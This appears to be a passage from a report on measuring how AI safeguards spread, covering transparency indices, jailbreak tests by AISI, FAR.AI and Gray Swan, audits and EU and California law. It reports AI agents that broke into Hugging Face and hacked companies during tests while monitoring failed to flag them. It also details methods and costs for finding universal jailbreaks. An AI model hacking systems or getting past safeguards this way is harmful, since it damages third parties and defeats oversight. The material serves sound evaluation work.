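Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. The next year they asked 19 companies to submit reports, and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) lists the 14 that did. Companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators, so the request itself may have improved disclosure.

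The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers rewrote the indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. The new companies can't explain all of the fall, because Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI all scored lower than in 2024, by 15.5 points on average, with Mistral down 37 and Amazon down two. Harder questions may explain some of the drop in these companies' scores. Clearer evidence comes from companies that stopped disclosing facts they used to publish. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

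A high score is also weak evidence of safeguards. IBM scored 95, the index's highest score ever, yet it has never published a safety framework that METR counts. About a third of the indicators concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model. The five Frontier Model Forum members that Wan and colleagues scored placed in the middle, although Forum members did best on the White House and Seoul promises.

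Forecasters would learn more from a few of the individual indicators. The 2025 list has separate indicators for safeguards in the developer's own products, for outside developers and for business customers. If those three stay unchanged, later editions could show whether disclosure is spreading from the flagship app to the services for outside developers and business customers.

### Benchmarks and incident counts

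Developers publish results from ability tests much more often than from safety tests. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), compares what the developers of seven well-known models reported on nine ability benchmarks and nine benchmarks for safety and responsible AI. Developers reported ability results for 36 of the 63 combinations of model and benchmark (57%), but safety and responsible AI results for only five of 63 (8%). Three of those five were for one model, Claude Opus 4.5.

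Stanford HAI acknowledges that the same developers run internal evaluations and red-teaming but seldom publish results on a shared set of tests. The 8% therefore shows that outsiders can't compare the models, which is an obstacle to forecasting, but it doesn't show that the developers failed to test for safety. Some of the listed benchmarks, such as Cybench, also measure dangerous ability rather than the strength of a safeguard.

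Incident counts might offer a way around poor disclosure, since journalists can report harm without a company's help. The AI Incident Database, whose editors review submitted cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collects cases automatically from news in several languages. It found 435 in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

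That difference shows how much a count depends on how it is collected. If the editors of the AI Incident Database caught 20% of all incidents in 2024 and 30% in 2025 (both shares are invented), the true totals would be 1,165 and about 1,207, a rise of under 4%. More people also used AI in 2025, so incidents could have increased even if each conversation had become safer.

Many incidents also have little to do with whether a developer installed a safeguard. In one 2025 case, scammers copied the website of a bankrupt fabric retailer, which they could have done with an open-weight model. Individual cases are more useful to a forecaster than the total number of incidents. In July 2025 xAI relaxed the safety filters on Grok, and users soon got the chatbot to praise Hitler. xAI then removed the posts and temporarily stopped Grok's text replies. The episode is a rare public example of a company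 weakening a working safeguard, and outsiders noticed within hours because the results appeared on a social network. A weaker filter in a private business tool could go unnoticed for much longer.

### What businesses say about their own controls

Stanford HAI and McKinsey, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI, also surveyed business leaders. The survey covers several regions and industries but not China, and the report gives no sample size with the results. The share of organisations without any policy on responsible AI fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025.

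This figure is weak evidence of rapid adoption because it comes from a question about the effects of such policies, where "have not implemented" was a possible answer. Having a policy also doesn't show that an organisation follows it, and respondents may have wanted to present their employers well. Their other answers were more modest. Average maturity rose from 2.0 to 2.3 on a four-point scale, where 2 means that an organisation is still integrating its practices and 3 means that all the necessary ones are in place. While 44% considered unintended actions by AI systems a relevant risk, only 29% said they were actively reducing it.

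| Main obstacle to responsible AI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in knowledge and training | 51% | 59% |
| Limited budget or resources | 45% | 48% |
| Uncertainty about regulation | 40% | 41% |
| Technical limitations | 32% | 38% |

If lack of knowledge is the main obstacle, safeguards that are on by default in the model should spread faster than ones each business has to choose and configure. Nearly all the indexed agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so a new default from one of these companies could speed up adoption among agents, as Cloudflare's default did for web encryption.

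The survey also gives a different impression of incidents than the databases do. In both years, 8% of organisations reported at least one incident. Among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, but this group is small and would number only 80 in a survey of 1,000 organisations. The share that rated their incident response as excellent fell from 28% to 18%, so respondents were not simply overrating themselves, at least on that question.

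### The same model through different routes

An inventory that gives each product a single yes or no will miss differences between the ways people access it. A chatbot app adds hidden instructions, moderation and search to the model. A company that buys access through the developer interface gets less of this and has to add its own.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the app as through the developer interface. For ChatGPT-5 the difference was much smaller, and the app behaved slightly worse. Forecasters therefore can't assume that the app is always better protected.

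Refusals also varied when Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, put 401 questions about social bias and safety to GPT-5.3 Instant in ChatGPT and through the developer interface. They asked each question three times, with and without web search. The model often refused a question in one setting and answered it in another. Chance explains some of this variation, since up to 21% of the questions got inconsistent answers even when the setting stayed the same.

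Testers can't easily recreate a chatbot app through the developer interface. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared the apps and developer interfaces of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the developer interface. Adding hidden instructions that had circulated publicly and changing the available settings did not reliably remove the gap. The study measured accuracy, bias and flattery rather than safeguards, and the researchers had to guess which version of a model each app was using. Even so, a safety test run only through the developer interface is weak evidence of what app users will get.

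Developers can also build a safeguard into the app rather than the model. For the 2026 elections, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT would show Americans voting information from Democracy Works, a non-profit, when they asked about registration or polling places. A company that builds a voter guide on an OpenAI model may have to find its own source for this information. To learn how much such a safeguard helps voters, testers would need to measure error rates separately for the app and for products built on the developer interface.

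### Models inside the laboratory

Developers also use their own models, often before release and sometimes without the safeguards that customers get. Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters in September 2026 that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" inside the laboratories (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). Chan thought this might have contributed to some recent incidents but did not name one.

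The companies have confirmed the gap in particular cases. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off during the July 2026 test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that the Claude models that hacked three companies during tests had been running without the monitoring and classifiers used on public versions. Both cases involved tests, so they don't show how often staff use unprotected models for everyday work.

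Testers have a good reason to switch off some safeguards, because a classifier that blocks hacking would also stop them from measuring how well the model can hack. But they can turn off the blocking and still isolate the model and monitor it. OpenAI had some monitoring, but Gioino reports that it failed to flag the agents' behaviour.

Internal use is harder to measure than a product because it has no launch date that outsiders can see and no customers who might notice a missing filter. The model may also have access to the company's own computers. Adoption lag has to be interpreted differently too, because the risk to outsiders can begin with the first internal use. Holding a model back until its safeguards are ready protects customers, but Hugging Face was harmed without being a customer of the model that attacked it.

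One remedy is to count internal use as another route when measuring coverage. In the earlier example, Norvane's classifier was live on all four customer routes by the end of March 2026, so coverage was 100%. If Norvane's own staff and test agents were still using Tern without the classifier, coverage would be four routes out of five, or 80%.

### Independent audits

Auditors with access to confidential information could settle many of these questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how far such auditing had spread by December 2025. Most outside evaluators had only the access ordinary users have. Only a few developers took part, all voluntarily, and evaluators depended on them for access and sometimes money. The evaluators mostly tested what models could do and rarely examined safeguards or how companies managed risk.

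The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, they see more confidential material and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the first level the peak of current practice, and count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first audits to reach it. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for leading developers and think the third and fourth are not yet feasible.

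Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain from wider auditing. They also know better than most people what access companies allow. Their account is consistent with the AI Agent Index, in which researchers could document outside testing for only three of 30 products.

Even a good audit can go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues found that assessments were done only once, while companies often updated their systems without letting evaluators check them again. An audit that confirms a filter works in March may not be reliable evidence about the version on sale in May. They suggest that audit findings should expire automatically when the conditions behind them change, with automated checks between the larger reviews.

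The history of other industries gives conflicting guidance on how soon audits might become normal. The United States began requiring approval of new drugs before sale only after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation industry leaders, by contrast, backed federal safety standards in 1926 because they thought aircraft could not succeed commercially without them. AI companies may come to a similar view if large customers or insurers start asking for audits. Some insurers already exclude harm caused by AI from their policies because they can't estimate the risk, and Brundage and colleagues argue that audits would give them the data to offer cover.

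## Tests of safeguards in released products

By late 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all had filters or monitoring against biological weapons on at least one product, so counting adopters would show no difference between the four companies. Testers have to attack these safeguards to find out whether they work. They usually look for a universal jailbreak, a single reusable attack that gets past a model's safeguards for most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or hacking.

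### The AI Security Institute's timings

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a comparison of two leading models released six months apart. Its experts timed how long they took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. They needed ten minutes for the older model, using a weakness that was already public, and more than seven hours for the newer one, which required them to develop a new attack.

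That is roughly a 40-fold increase, but two models don't make a trend. AISI does not name them, and if they come from different developers, the increase may reflect a difference between companies rather than progress over time. Luck matters too, because each figure comes from a single search. Suppose an expert is equally likely to succeed in every minute of searching. For two equally strong models, the chance that one search takes at least r times as long as the other search did is

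P = 1 / (1 + r)

With r = 40 this is 2.4%, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the gap. But under the same assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the true increase runs from almost no change to about 1,600-fold. The experts also needed a new attack, which is better evidence of progress than the ratio.

A forecaster who extended the line would expect experts to need about 280 hours to jailbreak a model released another six months later. AISI's later results, which concern hacking rather than biology, don't fit that trend. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI also broke GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round of testing before launch, sometimes within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks,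 but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

The red-team work that AISI lists up to 23 November 2026 includes no new measurement of how long experts take to jailbreak biology safeguards. It does include an automated method, published in February 2026, that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can search for jailbreaks, the hours an expert needs to find one will become a poorer measure of a safeguard's strength.

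AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that "progress is not universal". Some recent models fell to basic, widely available attacks, and some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. Experts often broke a model's safeguards against other kinds of misuse much faster than its safeguards against biological misuse. AISI attributes most of the variation to how much effort companies put into their defences and which models they choose to protect best.

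More capable models were not reliably safer. AISI compared models' scores on a hard science test with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. Ability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), so the many existing forecasts of ability can't replace forecasts of safeguard strength.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in California, names the models it tests, whereas AISI mostly does not. In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI's researchers ran the same attacks against the flagship models of four companies (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*).

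The researchers prepared 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. Half were technical requests that outside specialists reviewed, and half were plainer requests with an obvious harmful purpose. They built their attacks from 67 components, mostly adapted from public sources, which can combine in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together.

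Running every attack on every goal would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in three rounds. In the first, they tried each attack on eight goals per domain and dropped it for that model and domain if it worked on fewer than half. In the second, they tried the remaining attacks on 24 new goals and applied the same threshold. In the third, an attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the domain's goals, or 54 out of 72.

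| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Attacker skill made a large difference against the weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro the shares were about 2% and 46%. The expert had not tailored the attacks to any particular model, and tailored attacks would probably work better.

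Biology was the exception: random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, and although ten of the expert's attacks had worked on Grok 4.3, none worked on Grok 4.5. This suggests that protection against biological misuse has spread further than protection against other harms. However, the automated grader missed a third of the successful biology answers in a sample that people had checked. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, even an attack that always worked would score only 67%, below the 75% threshold. The miss rate must have varied between attacks, because ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did reach the threshold, but the grader's errors still make the absence of successful biology attacks less certain.

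### How FAR.AI estimates the cost

The $58 figure for Grok 4.5 is the roughly $3,650 spent on testing it, divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks found. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result by describing this as the price of an attack that works in every domain. The full report counts an attack if it is universal in at least one domain, and lists none for Grok 4.5 in biology.

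A simple average is also a poor guide to what an attacker would pay. Someone who needs only one jailbreak still has to check that it works reliably, and many of the 63 may be near-copies of one another. Timm and colleagues therefore also model an attacker who tries candidates one at a time:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-copies

The attacker first tests a candidate on eight requests and discards it if it fails on more than half. The attacker then tests each remaining candidate on 95 more requests, for a total of 103, which is enough to distinguish a true success rate of 85% from 75% with reasonable confidence.

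Suppose (these numbers are invented) that a fifth of candidates survive the quick test. The average candidate then needs 8 + 0.2 × 95 = 27 attempts. If one candidate in 50 is universal, the attacker makes about 1,350 attempts, which cost $135 at ten cents each. A correction of 1.5 for near-copies brings the total to about $200. Without the quick test, the same search would take 5,150 attempts and cost about $770 after the same correction.

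FAR.AI's cost figures for Grok 4.5 and hacking also vary with the method. The cost is $24 as a simple average, $206 for an attacker with the quick test and $954 for one without it. Costs can therefore be compared over time only if the method stays the same.

The $14,000 is only a lower limit on the cost of breaking a model's safeguards. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a thousand such attacks would. The limit depends on how many attacks the testers ran and what they cost, rather than on how strong the safeguard is, so a model that would cost $15,000 to break could get the same limit as one that would cost $15 million. Under the sequential method, Grok 4.5 gets the same $14,200 limit in biology that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol get in every domain.

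FAR.AI gets its headline figure, a more than hundredfold spread between models, by comparing a simple average with this limit. If the sequential method is used throughout, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206 in the four domains where FAR.AI found any. The limit for the two strongest models is still 69 to 139 times as high.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI turned its tests into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must reliably resist easily available attacks, using defences that other developers have already described publicly and deployed. A model that fails has weaker protection than its competitors have shown to be possible, though a model that passes may still be insecure.

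FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is a good measure of how far safeguards have spread because two of the four companies already meet it, so a lack of research can't explain why the other two don't. If FAR.AI had instead tested whether any model could withstand the best possible attacker, all four would probably have failed, and the result would have reflected the limits of current research.

It is harder to estimate how long their delay was. Anthropic switched on its classifiers almost fourteen months before the July test, but Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards took more than a year of work after they were introduced, so the first versions might have failed that test. FAR.AI had also found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 two weeks earlier, so Anthropic and OpenAI had reached this level at least one release before July.

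FAR.AI argues in its launch post that "security today is a choice, not a limit of technology". That is mostly fair, but security is expensive. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of time on GPUs, the chips that run AI models, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed price of one dollar an hour, that search cost more than $700,000, and it was only one part of testing one model. Competitors can copy a published method for free, but they still have to pay to find the vulnerabilities in their own version.

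Improvement in one domain doesn't guarantee improvement in the rest. Grok 4.5 didn't have the biology weaknesses of Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many universal jailbreaks in the other four domains.

FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted copy of its report before publication so that they could correct errors. Neither Google nor xAI appears to have replied publicly. Later results are erratic but suggest that xAI may have improved. In July, F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, gave Grok 4.3 a security score of 16.25, while the best recent flagship model scored 93.08. In August, it listed Grok 4.3 at 70.28 and Grok 4.5 at 45.20, the lowest score in its table. A later table, in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, lists Grok 4.7 High third, with 93.31.

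xAI's scores nearly caught up within months. F5 Labs' score for Grok 4.3 rose 54 points between two monthly editions, though the model's version number didn't change. Either F5 Labs changed its test or xAI changed its safeguards, and outsiders can't tell which from the scores.

### Two wider trackers

FAR.AI tested only seven models, counting the earlier versions. Two other projects cover many more.

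Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, had reports on 78 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* by early December 2026. It keeps its benchmark questions private so that developers can't train on them, and collects attacks through public competitions with prizes. Its two benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse cover 54 models and measure the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards.

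The second project is the Safety Index, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026. According to the firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines five evaluations and credits models for both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, and leaves out subjects on which people disagree about the right answer, such as political bias.

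| Tester | What the score measures | Source of the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak | Experts who adapt to the model |
| FAR.AI | Number of universal jailbreaks and the cost of finding one | A fixed set of 1,500 |
| Gray Swan | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Private benchmarks and public competitions |
| Artificial Analysis | Refusals of harmful requests, combined with answers to harmless ones | Four public evaluations and one of its own |

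Gray Swan's November results put Google behind OpenAI, as FAR.AI's did, but by much less.

| Model | Chemical misuse: successful attempts | Biological misuse: successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Google may have improved its safeguards between Gemini 3.1 and Gemini 4, but the two measures differ too much to compare directly. Gray Swan counts any attack that works once, while FAR.AI counts only attacks that work on most requests in a domain. Repeated attempts can also succeed despite a low success rate per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success against GPT-6.2 Astra in biology after 24 tries, and against Gemini 4 Neon after 11. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker learns from failures and a developer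 can ban an account after the first few.

The two testers also disagree about biology. FAR.AI found it the best-defended domain, while all three models in Gray Swan's results did slightly worse on biology than on chemistry. Gray Swan's biology attacks may be better than its chemistry attacks. Comparing models within one benchmark is therefore more reliable than comparing domains across two.

### Open-weight models

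Open-weight models generally do worse in these tests. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that they fared worst in a new tracker, apparently Gray Swan's, of how models behave as agents. In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, attempts to break Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from Nvidia's open-weight family, succeeded 11.4% of the time, the highest rate among 24 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra had the lowest rate, 0.3%.

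F5 Labs' results are more mixed. In August it ranked another Nvidia model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, fifth for security, only 0.03 points behind Claude Opus 5. In July it gave GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, a security score of just 46.58. GLM-5.2 is also one of the models AISI used to estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability.

An open-weight model's score depends on how testers run it. Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models on its own machines without separate safety filters, but tests closed models through their developers' own services, which may include filters. Testing an open-weight model without filters is a sensible way to study a determined attacker, who can download the model and leave the filters out, but it is less informative about a business that uses the same model through a cloud company with filters switched on.

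Even a good score has limited value for an open-weight model, because the test covered only the original copy. UK AI Security Institute researchers found that someone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals using basic methods. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, is optimistic about filtering the training data instead, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*.

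### Contradictory results for the same product

None of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, but AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its launch. Both results can be right because the tests differed. FAR.AI used a fixed set of attacks and deliberately left out more resource-intensive methods that adapt to the model's answers, while AISI's experts could adapt. AISI also attacked earlier versions, before OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses AISI reported. It studied long hacking tasks with tools, while FAR.AI scored written answers to chat messages.

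Testing every model on a fixed set of attacks makes comparisons between companies fair. The set becomes less useful over time, because developers can block those attacks without making their models much safer in general. For anyone using the leaderboard to follow progress, results for new attacks are therefore more reliable than a rising score on an old set.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran covert tests with less reassuring results than FAR.AI's. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 investigators obtained a workable plan for a serious attack from each of the four services in under 12 hours. Two plans involved explosives and two involved the electricity grid. Company officials generally responded that they would keep improving safety.

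The GAO needed only one usable plan from each service, a much easier standard to meet than success on 54 of 72 requests. It also tested the services before FAR.AI did, so the services may have been running older models then. Readers can't use its results to rank the companies, because the GAO gave each service only one of the two scenarios and identified the services by letter instead of name. The results show that a model can resist universal jailbreaks and still help with a particular attack, perhaps one that its developer's filters don't cover.

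The skill of the testers matters as much as the attacks. Gray Swan reports results for 4,508 competitors, of whom only 1,179 (26%) broke any model. If ten people were chosen at random from that group, there would be about a 5% chance that none of them had ever succeeded, in which case a model attacked only by those ten would look secure. AISI has skilled testers, but like other outside evaluators it depends on the companies for early access.

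Testers don't agree on what counts as a serious failure. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a shared severity scale for jailbreaks. The scale would grade each jailbreak by how much ability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Testers could then tell whether AISI's six-hour jailbreak and one of FAR.AI's 63 were similarly serious.

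### Results that go out of date

Like audits, these tests go out of date when a company updates its product. After AISI got past GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. A forecasting question about whether GPT-5.5's safeguards worked at launch might therefore have no answer, even though a government body had tested an earlier version.

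OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT in August 2026, within weeks of FAR.AI's test. The company said it kept the same safeguards, but the July result doesn't show how well they work on the updated model. FAR.AI had also tested GPT-5.6 Sol through the developer interface rather than in ChatGPT. Because OpenAI announced the update, readers of the leaderboard can know that the old score may no longer apply.

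Tests of monitoring can also be misleading when testers imitate the wrong attacker. In a case study AISI published in November 2026, the choice of attacker alone could undermine the claim that a monitor was reliable.

### The cost of refusing harmless requests

All 360 goals in FAR.AI's test are harmful, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. The Safety Index avoids this by averaging the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on the refusals.

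Suppose refusing harmful requests counts for two thirds of the score and answering harmless ones counts for the rest (an invented weighting). A strict model that refuses 98% of harmful requests but answers only 70% of harmless ones scores 88.7. A more precise model that refuses 92% and answers 95% scores 93.0. The strict model would score higher on a test of harmful requests alone, although a biologist would find it much less useful.

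Choosing the weight means judging how bad each mistake is. Many people would accept a great many unnecessary refusals to prevent one answer that helps with a biological weapon, and might prefer the strict model despite its lower score. The weight also matters commercially. Artificial Analysis developed the index's accompanying list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both make AI models.

A test that uses only harmful requests also misses improvements in how safeguards handle ordinary traffic. Anthropic's newer classifiers, for example, flag far less of this traffic than the first version refused.

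## What legal deadlines have done to the pace

In FAR.AI's tests, Google and xAI fell short of a standard that two of their rivals already met. A law can require such companies to catch up by a set date, so forecasters can compare what companies did before and after the deadline. They can also check whether the government kept to it, since governments sometimes postpone their own rules.

### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

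The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It has covered general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of these models must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Only the duty to address these risks directly concerns monitoring, access control and evaluation.

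For the first year the European Commission could not enforce these duties, and its AI Office held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order fixes and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

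Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing a voluntary code of practice. Euronews (2025) counted 26 early signatories in August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 full signatories in April 2026, but the Commission listed only 21 that September. Eight lesser-known firms had disappeared from the list and one had joined. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were on both lists. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricts innovation. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai were also missing. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

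Signing the code is weak evidence of a company's safety practices. Mistral, Europe's leading developer, signed the whole code and came last in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 ranking, while Meta came fourth. Mistral may have a safety framework that outsiders can't see, because the code requires signatories to give their frameworks to the AI Office but not to publish them in full.

### What companies published around the EU dates

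In late 2025, Wan and colleagues thought the Act had so far had minimal effect on transparency, because penalties had not begun and the code had appeared midway through their study. The Future of Life Institute found that by June 2026, as European and American deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller safety frameworks, though it says these have "weak teeth".

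The clearest changes to products concern labelling, which is not one of the three kinds of safeguard covered here. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are AI, and AI-generated content has had to carry marks that software can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. More than 180 organisations signed a separate code on labelling, and OpenAI reported extending its marks to audio.

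Smaller developers have barely reacted in public. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched the description pages of 4.2 million models, datasets and demonstration apps on Hugging Face about a month after fines became possible. Only 1,394 pages, about one in 3,000, mentioned the AI Act in a relevant way. Most of those contained a short statement that the owner complied or that users were responsible for complying.

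That is not a compliance rate, because the duties don't apply to many of these projects and a developer can comply without naming the Act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also found at least one product decision linked to the Act. The owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image models, said they had retired the models partly to prepare for it.

### Which EU dates held

The Act's hardest duties for businesses apply to high-risk systems, such as software that analyses CVs, evaluates school exams or assesses loan applications. In November 2025, the Commission proposed to postpone these duties, as Euronews reported.

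| Step | Original date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | Published on 10 July 2025, 69 days late |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Applied on time |
| National contact points for enforcement | 2 August 2025 | Eight of 27 countries had reported one by March 2026 |
| Enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Began on time |
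| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Moved to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems built into other products | 2 August 2027 | Moved to 2 August 2028 |

The date for the code comes from Jackson's *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (2025). Gao (2026), writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, took the figure for contact points from a European Parliament briefing. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the EU postponed the high-risk duties partly so that companies would first have the necessary technical standards and guidelines. Without a standard, a bank would have to guess how much testing its loan software needs.

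The two dates that held were fixed in the Act and needed little further work from others. The dates that slipped depended on experts finishing a document or national governments setting up an authority. Six dates are too few to establish a firm rule, but a forecaster can at least check months ahead whether the supporting documents exist.

Even where the deadlines held, the guidance came late. The European Commission issued its template for training-data summaries nine days before the duty to publish them began, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). It published its guidelines on transparency obligations 13 days before the labelling rules applied (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). On the same day, it adopted its procedures for enforcement against general-purpose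 models, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026).

The law postponing the high-risk duties took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before the original deadline for stand-alone systems. It gave companies that had waited another 16 months, after others had already paid to prepare on time. Some companies may wait again before the December 2027 deadline.

### California and New York

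California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, about three months after the governor signed it. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they have thirty days to publish the new version with a justification. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after industry lobbying.

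New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so researchers cannot yet compare the pace before and after. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

SB 53 has led companies to publish new documents, but at least one company may not be following its own. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework written for the law, in which it promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including hacking and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no tiers. The Midas Project, the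 watchdog that had also checked the Seoul promises, alleges at least three violations.

OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. It assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but according to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control. If a court agreed that there were three violations, the maximum penalty would be $3 million, which is a weak deterrent for a company of OpenAI's size.

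California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53. Unfair-competition claims can rest on breaches of other laws, so the case may still involve SB 53.

California's law on training data, AB 2013, also led companies to publish. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted documents, and that Anthropic's was the most detailed. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services. The publication rate among the three was therefore 100%, although readers learned much less about some models than others.

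### Safety frameworks before and after SB 53

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) is the best before-and-after test so far. It compares successive versions of companies' safety frameworks with the companies' own explanations of what changed. Across eight revisions that came with an explanation, the companies made 392 material changes, meaning changes to what a commitment requires, and failed to identify 64% of them clearly. For about half of that 64%, the company named the type of commitment but not how it had changed.

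| Measure | Before 1 January 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes not clearly identified | 60% (92 of 153) | 67% (160 of 239) |
| Changes to existing commitments that weakened or removed them | 78% | 72% |

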